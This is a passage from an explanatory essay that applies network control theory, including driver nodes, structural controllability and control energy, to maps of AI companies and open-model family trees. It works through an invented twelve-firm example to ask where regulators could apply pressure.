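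An influx of small firms could explain all three trends. Suppose a thousand new companies enter the network with one reported deal each. The most active tenth now includes a hundred more companies, so its share rises, and the gap between the typical company and the leaders widens. But each leader's share of the total falls slightly, which raises the equivalent number. The data therefore show that activity is becoming more unequal across a growing network, but not that the leaders are taking a larger share of that activity.

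### Family trees of models

The network of models is easier to observe, at least for open-weight models. Most developers who publish such models use the website Hugging Face, where they can record which earlier model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. An edge can mean that a developer fine-tuned the parent (trained it further), quantised it (compressed it by storing its weights less precisely), or attached an adapter (a small trained add-on). Developers can also merge several models, which gives the result more than one parent.

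One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. At the time of the study, the tree contained the original and 146 models derived from it, many of them by outside developers. The original had 18 children, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one of the two had far more descendants than the other. The tree was five generations deep, while some other families have nearly 40 generations.

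Models inherit traits imperfectly along these edges. Laufer and colleagues compared each model's descriptive data, such as its licence, languages and task. Members of the same family resembled one another much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. If developers changed their models in random directions, siblings should differ from each other more than from the parent. The result suggests that something outside the family, such as user demand or the software that developers share, pushes the children in the same direction.

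The changes in individual traits fit this explanation:

- **Licences.** These differed between parent and child in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, and mostly moved from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence, which is a warning to any provider that hopes to steer its model's descendants by contract.
- **Tasks.** The stated task changed in 23 per cent of cases.
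- **Languages.** Parents often supported many languages, while their descendants tended to support only a few, usually including English.
- **Documentation.** A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation marked as automatically generated.

Developers write all of this about their own models. Laufer and colleagues did not test how the models behave, so the study can't show, for example, how much of a parent's tendency to refuse dangerous requests survives in its grandchildren. The trees also leave out every relationship that developers did not record. For example, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 that differ only in size count as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a separate base model.

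### Who supplies the open models that people download

A family tree of models shows what developers built but not what anyone uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) estimates use from Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To get closer to real use, the paper counts at most one download per user per day. Most of its analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because many of those downloads come from automated software that fetches a model without using it.

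Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then collapsed as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt Stable Diffusion and publish the results. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and those from American developers 15.8 per cent. Most of the rest came from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14 per cent. Concentration fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025, with Chinese companies as the new leaders. Because the leaders changed so quickly, they may have changed again since the records end.

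Longpre and colleagues also found a layer of intermediaries that hardly anyone had measured before. These groups convert other developers' models into formats that run on ordinary computers or in popular software, but train no large models of their own. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4 per cent, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent.

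This makes it harder to say who supplies a model. When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from an intermediary, a researcher can credit the download to either the intermediary or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each for different purposes. The two organisations also give a controller different options, because Alibaba decides what the next Qwen model will be like, while the intermediary could add a warning to the current one, or stop distributing it, without Alibaba's consent.

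Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one downloaded copy may serve millions of people or none. They also leave out closed models, which account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, according to an estimate cited by Longpre and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies has comparable records for closed models. Open models are also becoming harder to trace back to their training data. Models whose developers had disclosed and released their training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022, but only about 39 per cent by 2025.

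### From documented links to influence

These are the best maps available, but none is yet the kind of network that control theory requires. Some edges are missing because companies keep many contracts private, and others because Cen and colleagues searched only in English and from 36 starting points. Missing edges can distort a search for driver nodes as well as leave it incomplete. A node with no incoming edges must be in every set of drivers, so a chip supplier could be counted as a driver node just because its own suppliers are missing from the map. Other edges are out of date. A deal reported in 2023 stays in the four-year network even if it has since lapsed.

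The recorded edges also differ in meaning. In Cen and colleagues' data, a supply edge runs from the supplier to the customer, but when one organisation builds on another's product without a deal between them, the edge runs from the user to the maker. For example, an edge runs from the Korean conglomerate SK Group to Nvidia because SK's chip-making arm uses Nvidia's software to simulate its factories. When employees move between companies, the edge runs from the old employer to the new one. Partnerships, which are among the most common relationships, normally count as edges in both directions. Hostile relationships can also place actors in the same community. The community-detection algorithm grouped the United States with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, presumably because so many articles are about American restrictions on Chinese firms.

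Even where the direction of supply is clear, influence may run the other way. Reddit is upstream of OpenAI because it licenses its users' posts to OpenAI, in a deal worth an estimated $70 million. Reddit could hurt OpenAI by withholding the posts, but OpenAI could also hurt Reddit by letting the agreement expire. In September 2026, investors were still arguing over whether such deals were good or bad for Reddit. The dataset's 26 documents about this relationship show that it exists, but not which company has more power over the other.

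The strength of an edge is even harder to determine. Cen and colleagues weight edges by the number of reported relationships, which partly reflects how much journalists write about a company. In February 2026, 31 documents covered Nvidia's plans to invest in OpenAI. Some put the amount at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion. Nvidia's chief executive said the $100 billion figure was "never a commitment".

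Calculating which nodes must be controlled requires knowing how a change in one node's state affects another's, which depends on the state the controller cares about. Suppose a regulator wants to raise the share of products that AI firms test before release. The glass maker Corning has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Amazon's data centres with optical fibre, but it probably has no influence over how Amazon tests its models, so the edge between them should have a strength of zero for this purpose. An insurer with a much smaller contract might have a great deal of influence. Lin's method doesn't require the exact strengths, but someone still has to decide which of them are zero, and a list of business deals doesn't provide enough information to do that.

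To measure influence directly, researchers would have to observe what happens downstream when something changes upstream. They could have done this when Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026. A customer that already had a second supplier could have switched within hours, while another with an identical contract might have had to suspend its product. Both customers would appear as the same kind of edge in Cen and colleagues' data and in Bommasani and colleagues' map. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that dependencies look alike in their map even when the relationships behind them differ.

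## Which AI nodes does the theory pick, and how firm is the answer?

Nobody yet knows which edges in the maps of real AI networks carry influence. We can still try the method on an invented network, where every edge carries influence by definition. The twelve firms below and the links between them are made up for illustration.

### A twelve-firm example

Foundry F makes chips for designer D, which supplies two clouds, C1 and C2. C1 rents computing to model provider L1, and C2 rents it to model provider L2. Both providers supply R, a router company that runs an orchestration layer. R serves four applications, A1 to A4. A fifth application, A5, buys directly from L1. Every edge runs from supplier to customer.

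Each supplier is matched with one customer that it can steer, and the firms left without a matched supplier are the driver nodes. F can only be matched with D, and each cloud only with its model provider. L2's only customer is the router, R, so L2 is matched with R and L1 with A5. D can be matched with either cloud, and R with any one of A1 to A4. These seven matches leave five of the twelve firms without a matched supplier, so N_D = 5. The two choices of cloud and four choices of application give eight minimum driver sets, each consisting of F, one cloud and three of the applications A1 to A4.

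| Firm | Edges | Minimum driver sets that include it (out of 8) | N_D if the firm disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry F | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Designer D | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Clouds C1 and C2 (each) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Provider L1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Provider L2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Router R | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Applications A1 to A4 (each) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Application A5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The router, which is the biggest hub, is never a driver, and neither are the chip designer and the two model providers, the kinds of company that most AI regulation proposals are about. The drivers average 1.2 edges each, compared with 2 for all twelve firms.

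The last column applies a second test. Liu and Barabási call a node "deletion critical" if its loss would raise N_D. The four deletion-critical firms are D, L1, L2 and R, and none of them is ever a driver. They don't need an input of their own because a supplier can already steer them, and they pass that control on to a customer. A firm can therefore matter for control even if it is in no driver set.

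### Why the end of the chain dominates the count

The example has five drivers and five applications. The numbers match because each of the seven other firms can steer a different customer, so the shortfall equals the number of firms without customers. If R served a thousand applications instead of four, the ecosystem would have 1,008 firms and need 1,001 drivers, 999 of them among R's applications.

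The same rule holds for any family tree of models in which each model has at most one parent. Every model with children can be matched with one of them, and no two parents compete for the same child. The matching therefore has one edge per parent, and N_D equals the number of childless models. (The drivers themselves need not be the childless ones. The base model, for example, is always a driver.)

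In the tree of 147 models that Laufer and colleagues traced from IBM's Granite 3.1, 16 of the base model's 18 children have no children of their own. The other two must each have at least one childless descendant, so full control takes at least 18 drivers. Every minimum set includes the base model and 17 of its 18 children. Thirteen of those children are just quantised copies of the base model. Full control would include being able to make one copy more cautious and another less cautious, which probably no one would want.

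Many other families would also have a high proportion of drivers. Laufer and colleagues found that many are "broadcast in nature", with one model producing many direct copies and variants. Merged models are an exception to the rule because they have several parents. If two parents have only one child between them, one parent is left without a match, so N_D can exceed the number of childless models but can't fall below it.

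These numbers are large because one parent can't set its children independently, but no regulator needs to put each child in a different state. A safety rule is usually meant to move all applications in the same direction. Liu and Barabási note that in networks with many more end points than starting points, nodes that share a source tend to behave in correlated ways. The shared suppliers that make N_D high can therefore also make a uniform standard easier to spread.

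Different firms in the example matter if the regulator has a more realistic aim. A regulator who wanted to nudge all five applications through one firm, as close to them as possible, would choose L1, which reaches A5 directly and the others through R. Blocking L1 might not cut them all off, because R could still get models from L2. To stop the whole flow at a single firm, the regulator would have to act on F or D. Neither L1 nor D is in any minimum driver set.

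### Small changes to the map

F is in every driver set only because the map shows none of its suppliers. If the map included the company that sells F its lithography machines, N_D would still be five, but that company would be in every driver set and F would be in none.

The choice of nodes also depends on the direction of influence, since customers can influence their suppliers too. If every edge in the example were reversed, N_D would still be five, but the only minimum driver set would be the five applications. A regulator who relied on the original directions would act on the foundry and a cloud instead of two of the applications.

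Some edges that would matter commercially don't affect the driver sets. L1's supply of models to the router, R, belongs to no maximum matching, so the eight driver sets would stay the same if L1 stopped serving R, even though R would lose one of its two sources of models.

The result also depends on treating each firm as having one state that pushes all its customers in fixed proportions. That may suit a mill, but a company that sells access through an API can set different prices, usage limits and safety filters for each customer. Liu and Barabási review an alternative by Nepusz and Vicsek (2012) that puts the states on the edges. Each node then works like a switchboard, combining what arrives on its incoming edges and sending a different mix along each outgoing edge. A node must be a driver if it has more outgoing edges than incoming ones. (There is an extra rule for separate parts of a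 network where every node has equal numbers of both.)

In the example, this method gives a single set of four drivers: F, D, L1 and R. Three of the four, including the router, were in none of the earlier sets. Nepusz and Vicsek's drivers tend to be hubs with many outgoing edges, so the claim that drivers avoid hubs depends on whether the controller wants to steer the condition of each firm or what passes between firms.

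### What happens when nodes also change by themselves

The model so far assumes that a firm's state changes only when a neighbour or a controller pushes it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, argue that Liu and colleagues' main results come from this assumption. But species die off at their own rates, proteins break down, and a neuron's activity returns to its usual level when nothing stimulates it. Similarly, a firm that tested its products more thoroughly under pressure may drift back to its old habits once the pressure ends.

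Cowan and colleagues add a term for this to the equation for each node:

dxᵢ/dt = −pᵢxᵢ + Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ

The two sums are the effects of the neighbours and of the controller's inputs, as before. The new term, −pᵢxᵢ, returns node i to its resting level at rate pᵢ. Liu and colleagues' model allows such terms only as edges from a node to itself, and the data they used mostly left those edges out. Cowan and colleagues point out that many natural systems settle back to rest after a disturbance, which a network without any such terms can never do.

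The extra term gives each node an edge to itself. No two of these self-edges share a starting node or an end node, so together they form a maximum matching in which every node is matched. N_D is then 1 for every network, whatever its wiring.

The proof uses Lin's theorem, which requires only that some choice of strengths makes the system controllable. Cowan and colleagues set the strength of every edge between nodes to zero, give every node a different rate of return and apply the same input to all of them. One signal can then steer all the nodes because its effect fades at a different rate in each one.

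Suppose a town council has to send the same amount of flour to two bakeries. The first loses a tenth of its stock by the next day, and the second loses half. The council wants to raise the first bakery's stock by 100 sacks and the second's by 60. It can send each bakery 100 sacks today, which will leave 90 at the first and 50 at the second tomorrow, and then send each another 10.

Cowan and colleagues also prove that the input only has to go to the smallest set of nodes from which all the others can be reached. They keep just one path from the input to each node, set all the other edges to zero and again choose rates that don't coincide. The set is F alone in the twelve-firm example and IBM's base model in the Granite tree. A network made up of many separate families would still need only one input, but the controller would have to apply it to every family's base model.

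Loops make the answer even less informative. If each customer in the example also influenced its supplier, every firm could reach every other, and controlling any one of the twelve would be enough. The calculation would then give a regulator no reason to choose the foundry over application A3.

Cowan and colleagues don't recommend steering real networks with one input. They call such a conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks", and they use it to question whether structural controllability is the right tool. They think it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that some states can be reached only with excessively large inputs. If the two bakeries lost 49 and 50 per cent of their stock instead, the council would have to send each bakery 4,000 sacks today and take 1,940 back tomorrow to get the same result.

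One input also can't keep many quantities at chosen levels. Cowan and colleagues note that this takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. An input at F could in theory bring each of the five applications to its chosen level at the same moment, but keeping them there would take at least five inputs. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, who usually wants a standard to last.

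They also concede that leaving out the nodes' own dynamics may be reasonable when a controller acts much faster than the nodes change by themselves. A provider can shut down an API in minutes, while a customer's testing habits might take months to drift, so the original model may be a fair approximation for the shutdown but a poor one for a testing rule. Structural controllability can't capture such differences of degree, because it treats every strength as either zero or nonzero. A rate of return of one per cent a year counts the same as 50 per cent a day.

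### How alike are the nodes?

Cowan and colleagues' result requires the nodes' rates to be independent of one another. In *Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014), including Liu and Slotine from the original 2011 paper, studied what happens when they aren't. They showed that if every node returns to rest at exactly the same rate, N_D is the same as if none returned at all. An input's effect then fades equally fast at every node, so timing can't separate them.

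Between these extremes, the number of drivers, N_D, depends mainly on the most common rate. It falls as the variety of rates grows and is lowest when all rates are equally common. Zhao and colleagues call the one-input result "specious" as a description of real systems. But they agree with Cowan and colleagues that structural controllability is the wrong tool when the nodes' own dynamics matter, and they instead use the exact method, which uses eigenvalues.

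Their formula gives the following results for the twelve firms:

| Rates of return | N_D |
|---|---|
| All twelve firms have the same rate | 5 |
| The five applications share a rate, and every other firm has its own | 5 |
| Three applications share one rate, two share another, and every other firm has its own | 3 |
| All twelve firms have different rates | 1 |

Similarity among the applications alone is enough to bring N_D back to five. Small companies that sell similar products to similar customers may well respond to pressure similarly, though surely not identically. Researchers haven't measured these rates for AI firms, so they can't say which row is closest to the truth.

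Biologists face the same choice. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (2018) considers three assumptions about the worm's cells: that all have the same dynamics, that neurons have one kind and muscles another, or that every cell is different. Its results hold under the first two. An analyst of the AI ecosystem could give all clouds one rate and all applications another, but would need some evidence that firms of the same type behave alike.

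The statistician Cosma Shalizi was harsher after reading an early version of Cowan and colleagues' paper. In the 2011 blog post *Q: Is Control controlled by its need to control?*, Shalizi called Liu and colleagues' result "irrelevant to any real-world network". Zhao and colleagues' later work suggests that this goes too far, because the original count is correct when the nodes are alike. But their work supports Shalizi's more general point that controllability is a yes-or-no property. A network is controllable if some input would work, even one that nobody could hope to apply.

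Shalizi found two claims in the 2011 paper especially striking. The first was that one can learn a lot about how a network can be controlled from the number of edges at each node, and the second was that most complex networks are very hard to control. Shalizi thought Cowan and colleagues had undermined the first claim and refuted the second. This disappointed Shalizi, because it would have been useful to learn so much from edge counts alone. Shalizi concluded that people who ignore the network will make mistakes, but that the network alone doesn't give them enough information.

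### Has anyone done this for a real AI network?

Nobody appears to have published the driver nodes of a real AI network, whether of organisations, models or running agents. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by several other measures but did not calculate driver nodes.

The calculation would be easy. Their data are public, and the standard matching algorithm would need at most on the order of 2.5 million steps for their main network, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Deciding which edges to include is harder. For example, partnerships count as edges in both directions, so two partners can be matched with each other and neither needs to be a driver. Leaving partnerships out could therefore raise N_D considerably.

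Regulators also complicate the calculation. The data include an edge from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority to Google, because the authority has given Google a special status that allows stricter rules. A regulator with no incoming edges would belong to every minimum driver set, so the regulator would appear among the nodes it is supposed to control. An analyst would have to remove the controller from the network before running the calculation.

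*Controllability Analyses on Firm Networks Based on Comprehensive Data* (2016), the closest published work, applied control theory to transactions between ordinary firms in Japan. It sorted the firms into groups, including "necessary drivers" and "necessary followers", separately for control through demand and control through supply. With demand-side control, most service industries had large shares of necessary drivers, while manufacturing and wholesale had large shares of necessary followers. With supply-side control, the industries with large shares of necessary drivers included IT, construction and agriculture. As in the twelve-firm example, which firms must be controlled depends on the direction of influence. The method couldn't account for the size of each transaction.

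*Intervention scenarios to enhance knowledge transfer in a network of firm* (2020) used driver nodes to choose which firms to support so that others would keep enough knowledge to stay in the network. This required an equation for how each firm's stock of knowledge changes, and nobody has a similar equation for the safety practices of AI companies. The paper also identified the drivers from the initial network, before any firm had left, so they could become out of date as the network changed.

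*Quantifying the importance of firms by means of reputation and network control* (2021) ranks drivers by their "control contribution". In any minimum set, each driver controls its own separate part of the network, and a firm's contribution combines how often it is a driver with how large a part it then controls. In the twelve-firm example, F is always a driver and controls an average of 5.5 firms, counting itself, so its contribution is 46 per cent. C2 has 17 per cent, C1 has 12.5 per cent, and applications A1 to A4 have about 6 per cent each. The model providers and the router have zero. C2 ranks above C1 even though C1 can reach all five applications and C2 only four, so this ranking too may not suit a regulator who cares about reach.

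There is even less research on networks of running agents. *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies of consensus and of control with few inputs focused mainly on human networks and physical sensors. It also points out that a central operator of a network of language models can change the connections between them. Liu and colleagues' theorem identifies where to apply inputs when the connections are fixed. An operator who can change them could instead link a hard-to-steer agent directly to one already under control.

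## How much effort does control through a few nodes take?

To raise the stocks of two nearly identical bakeries by 100 and 60 sacks with equal deliveries, the town council had to send each bakery 4,000 sacks one day and take back 1,940 the next. Engineers measure this effort by control energy, which is the sum of the squared inputs over time. The council's plan has an energy of 4,000² + 1,940², or nearly 20 million. For the less similar pair of bakeries, delivering 100 sacks to each one day and 10 the next had the same result with an energy of 10,100.

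The energy also depends on the target. Suppose the council wanted to raise both of the nearly identical bakeries' stocks by 80 sacks. It could do nothing on the first day and send each bakery 80 sacks on the second, which takes an energy of 6,400. Raising one bakery's stock by 100 sacks and the other's by 60 adds the same 160 sacks to the town but takes about 3,000 times as much energy.

### The Gramian

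Control theorists calculate these differences from a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

W = ∫₀ᵀ e^(Aτ) B B′ e^(A′τ) dτ

As before, A contains the strengths of the edges and B shows where the inputs act. T is the time allowed, and a prime marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The factor e^(Aτ) describes how a change in one node has affected all the others after a time τ. Let v be the difference between the state the controller wants at time T and the state the system would have reached by itself. The least energy that closes this gap is

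E = v′ W⁻¹ v

The inverse W⁻¹ exists exactly when the system is controllable. If W is barely invertible, W⁻¹ has enormous entries, just as dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result. The system is then controllable in theory, but some targets require inputs far too large to apply.

Each eigenvector of W is a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes in the nodes' states. A change of size 1 in that direction takes an energy of 1 divided by the eigenvector's eigenvalue. For the nearly identical bakeries, with a sum over the two days in place of the integral, the energy is lowest, at 0.4, in the direction where both stocks rise together, and highest, at about 25,000, in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

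The range of energies is much wider in large networks. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, studied undirected networks that settle back to rest after a disturbance. When they drove real networks through a single node, the energies needed to move them in different directions spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude, almost regardless of the wiring. The highest energy grew roughly as e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of nodes and N_D here is the number of driver nodes the controller chooses to use. For a network of 100 nodes, this is about 10⁴³ with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty.

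They also found that the network can be moved with little effort in about as many directions as there are driver nodes. A controller with one input can therefore move the network easily in roughly one direction, and any other direction takes much more effort. If the controller puts its sensors on the driver nodes, the changes that take the most effort to cause are also the ones it would measure least accurately.

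### What each extra node in a chain costs

A simple chain shows where the large numbers come from. Each node's state changes at a rate equal to the state of the node before it, and only the first node receives an input. All the states start at 0, and the controller wants the last one to be 1 and the others to be 0 at time T. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, give the Gramian for this chain. For n nodes, it leads to a least energy of

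E = (2n − 1) [(2n − 2)! / (n − 1)!]² / T^(2n−1)

| Nodes in the chain | Energy if T = 1 | Energy if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 720 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 100,800 | 0.010 |
| 5 | about 25 million | 0.025 |
| 6 | about 10 billion | 0.10 |

The two-node chain is the car from earlier, with speed as the first node and position as the second. The driver has to move the car one unit and stop there, so the best plan is to accelerate for the first half of the trip and brake for the second. Each additional node adds one more change of sign to the best input. The path from foundry to application in the twelve-firm example has six nodes. For a chain of that length with T = 1, the best input starts at 332,640, changes sign five times and ends at −332,640.

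That plan also requires extreme precision. If the controller stops with a thousandth of the plan left, the first node is at about 328 instead of 0.

In this model, allowing more time reduces both the energy and the size of the input needed. Given ten times as long, the six-node chain takes an energy of about 0.1, and the input never exceeds 0.34. Longer chains need more time, because adding a node to a chain of n nodes multiplies the energy by 4(4n² − 1)/T², where T is the time allowed. The extra node therefore raises the energy unless T is at least about 4n.

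Controlling less regular networks also takes much more energy when the deadline is short. In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) calculated the energy needed to control a 20-node network through one node. For short deadlines, the energy needed to reach the hardest target was roughly inversely proportional to the 36th power of the time allowed, so doubling the time would reduce the energy by a factor of nearly 70 billion.

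### When waiting doesn't help

The nodes in this chain keep everything they receive, so a small input has a growing effect if the controller waits. In many systems, effects fade instead. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain in which each node passes on half of its state at every step and keeps nothing. To get 1 unit to the sixth node, the controller has to put 32 units into the first, which takes an energy of 32², or 1,024. For n nodes, the energy is 4^(n−1). Waiting longer doesn't reduce it, because earlier inputs have already left the chain.

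If each node doubled the signal instead of halving it, the controller could reach any target of size 1 with an energy of at most 1, however long the chain was. The two chains have the same wiring and single driver node, so Lin's method gives the same result for both. An analyst of the AI supply chain would also need to know whether influence fades along it, for instance through leakage between chips and their final uses.

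The same problem arises when nodes tend to return to their earlier behavior. Liu and Barabási explain in their review that taking more time no longer saves energy when the controller is trying to hold a system away from the state it returns to by itself. A firm that relaxes its testing whenever the pressure drops won't respond to years of very gentle pressure the way the passive chain would.

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control with few inputs, describes a more encouraging case, in which one driver can control a ring of any size with energy below a fixed limit if the ring's edges are sufficiently stronger in one direction than in the other. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (Bof, Baggio and Zampieri, 2015) reports that networks are hard to control when all their nodes have similar centrality,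 a measure of a node's importance. AI supply chains are far from uniform, which may help a controller. But the halving chain is as one-directional as a network can be, and the energy needed to control it still grows exponentially.

### A fixed number of drivers or a fixed share

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a more general result for stable symmetric networks, in which neighbours affect each other equally and disturbances die out. If the number of control nodes stays fixed while the network grows, the energy needed to reach the hardest target grows exponentially. To keep that energy below a fixed limit, the number of control nodes must grow in proportion to the network's size.

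Suppose the pattern that fades most slowly keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each step. By the formula, reaching the hardest target of size 1 in a network of 100 nodes takes an energy of at least 218 million with one control node. With ten control nodes, the lower bound falls to 1.3. It is also 1.3 for a network of 1,000 nodes with 100 control nodes. These bounds hold however long the controller waits and whichever nodes it controls.

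Controlling a tenth of the nodes doesn't guarantee that control will take little energy, because the controller may choose the wrong ones. Pasqualetti and colleagues divided a ring into equal segments and controlled the two end nodes of each. The energy stayed the same as they added segments, but not when they placed the same number of inputs at random. They recommend controlling nodes at the boundaries between clusters, since the energy then depends on how hard each cluster is to control and how strongly the clusters affect one another, but not on the size of the whole network.

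In *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the driver nodes that the matching method selects. They called a network practically controllable if the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of its Gramian was low enough for a computer to find inputs that reach the target despite rounding errors. Among artificial networks with 100 nodes and an average of six or eight edges per node, almost none of those that needed few drivers were practically controllable. Of 18 real networks that Liu and colleagues had studied in 2011, 15 were practically uncontrollable with the minimum set of drivers.

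They attribute this to the longer chains that fewer drivers leave. They measured the shortest path from the drivers to each node, and the longest of these paths largely determined the energy needed. This partly reverses the earlier ranking of networks. A star looks hard to control because it needs many drivers, but none of its nodes is far from an input. A network that needs only one driver looks easy, but some of its nodes may be at the end of a very long chain.

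A few extra inputs can therefore save a lot of energy. In the six-node chain with T = 1, a second input at the fourth node would reduce the energy from about 10 billion to no more than 720, because the controller could then treat nodes 4 to 6 as a chain of three. Chen and colleagues reduced the energy for one chain by nearly seven orders of magnitude with an extra input near the middle. In the real networks, they first gave separate inputs to the nodes that had never reached their targets, which made 17 of the 18 networks practically controllable. Further inputs along the longest chains cut the energy by several more orders of magnitude in the networks that still needed a lot of it.

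In the twelve-firm example, this approach favours the model providers, which were in none of the minimum driver sets. If the drivers are F, C2 and A2 to A4, application A5 is four edges from the nearest driver. The best place for a sixth input is L1, which puts every firm within two edges of a driver. If C1 is a driver instead of C2, the best place is L2.

### Are hubs cheaper to control through?

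In a 2012 paper, Yan and colleagues found that driving a node with more edges doesn't generally take less energy. A hub is close to many nodes and can reach them quickly, but it affects them in similar ways, and steering similar nodes separately takes a lot of energy.

Ballotta and colleagues describe a study of brain networks with a different result. Each network had 90 regions and could in theory be controlled from a single one. The energy needed for control varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region, and was lowest for certain hubs. No region was more than three edges from these hubs, while some regions were five edges from certain areas that process sound and vision. In these networks, the advantage of short paths seems to have outweighed the disadvantage of similar followers.

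But the brain's hubs are densely connected to one another, so adding more hubs was not the best choice. Inputs at several hubs reach many of the same regions and still leave outlying regions far from any input. The smallest sets that put every region within one connection of an input included regions with few, moderate and many connections. These sets contained about a tenth of the 90 regions, and control through them took about as much energy as driving all 90.

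### Inputs that computers can't calculate

Even a controller with unlimited energy would have to work out which inputs to apply. Sun and Motter simulated this for random networks averaging ten edges per node. In theory, one driver was enough in every case. They calculated the best inputs on a computer and counted an attempt as a success if it ended within a millionth of a unit of the target state. With few drivers, every attempt failed. Success became common only when they drove about 20 per cent of the nodes, and the change from failure to success was more abrupt in larger networks.

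More precise arithmetic would help little, because the required precision grows exponentially as the number of drivers falls. It also made little difference whether Sun and Motter chose hubs, poorly connected nodes or random nodes as drivers. *Global network control from local information* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need the inverse of the Gramian, but it also performs worse when the Gramian is nearly non-invertible.

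Another obstacle is that these inputs can send the network on long detours. With 15 per cent of the nodes driven, moving a network's state by a hundredth of a unit took it along a path about 100,000 units long. Sun and Motter explain that such detours are necessary because some nodes have no input of their own. If the neighbours of such a node are pushing it up, the controller can lower it only by first changing the neighbours until they push it down. Those neighbours may have no inputs either, in which case the controller has to change their neighbours first.

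Part of the difficulty comes from planning all the inputs in advance. Liu and Barabási note that such plans are very sensitive to noise and that engineers usually prefer feedback, in which the controller measures the system and keeps correcting the inputs. A regulator could do the same by reviewing a rule every year. Feedback makes errors less damaging, but it can't strengthen an input's effect on distant nodes.

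### What could energy mean for a regulator?

Nobody has measured control energy for a government. Liu and Barabási note that the right measure of effort depends on the application. A rocket's fuel use is proportional to its thrust, so engineers add up the thrust without squaring it, while the energy lost in some electrical circuits is proportional to the square of the voltage.

For a regulator, the natural counterpart is the cost of enforcement. If the input is the number of inspectors, the cost is roughly proportional to it, and squaring the input would exaggerate the cost of a large operation. If the input is the size of a penalty, squaring it may be more accurate, since companies fight large fines harder than small ones. One fine of $10 million would then take as much effort as a hundred fines of $1 million, though the real relationship could be quite different.

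Control energy also leaves out the effort of gaining authority over a node. In the formulas, an extra driver can only reduce the energy, so driving every node takes the least. But a regulator needs a law, staff and information for each kind of firm it acts on, so it has to weigh putting strong pressure on a few firms against the extra work of putting light pressure on many.

Penalties usually have a legal maximum, which limits the input at any one moment, not the total over time. Such a limit makes the deadline critical. The controller of the six-node chain would keep the largest input as small as possible by switching between pushing and pulling at full strength. That strength would still have to be 122,880 when T = 1, but only about 0.12 when T = 10. These figures don't carry over to firms, but a regulator who acts far upstream probably needs to allow more time than one who acts on the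 applications directly.

The analogy is weakest for how the inputs vary over time. The most efficient plan for the six-node chain alternates between pushing and pulling, as if a regulator fined a chip designer, then subsidised it, then fined it again, which a legislature would be unlikely to approve. The plan can also require values that many real quantities can't take. The share of products that a firm tests must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so a plan that takes it to minus 5,000 per cent on the way to a small improvement is meaningless. Even before reaching those limits, firms would probably stop responding in proportion to the pressure, and the linear model would no longer apply. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) gives a formula for inputs when large states are also penalised, which discourages extreme values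 but doesn't rule them out.

Most of the very high energy estimates are for moving the whole network to the state that is hardest to reach, which a regulator rarely needs to do. Klickstein and colleagues found that the energy falls exponentially as the controller sets targets for fewer nodes. In their three-node example, it fell from 382 to 66 when they set a target for one node instead of all three. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports that predictions of the energy improve when they include the distance from the driver nodes to the target nodes.

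Control also takes less effort when a rule pushes all applications the same way, which is more like giving both bakeries 80 sacks than splitting the flour 100–60. A model provider can strengthen a safety filter for everyone while knowing little about its customers. A rule that restricts only some users is hard to apply if the provider can't tell them apart from the rest. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a rule of this kind, and the company had only hours to comply. With more time, it could presumably have built a way to check its users' nationality, and Americans might have kept their access.

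## Which nodes matter when effects are not proportional to causes?

In the linear model, doubling an input always doubles its effect, but firms seldom respond that way. Their response can have a threshold, as when a firm ignores one rival that starts testing its products more thoroughly but follows once several have done so. It can also saturate, as when a firm already tests everything it sells and more pressure can't make it test more.

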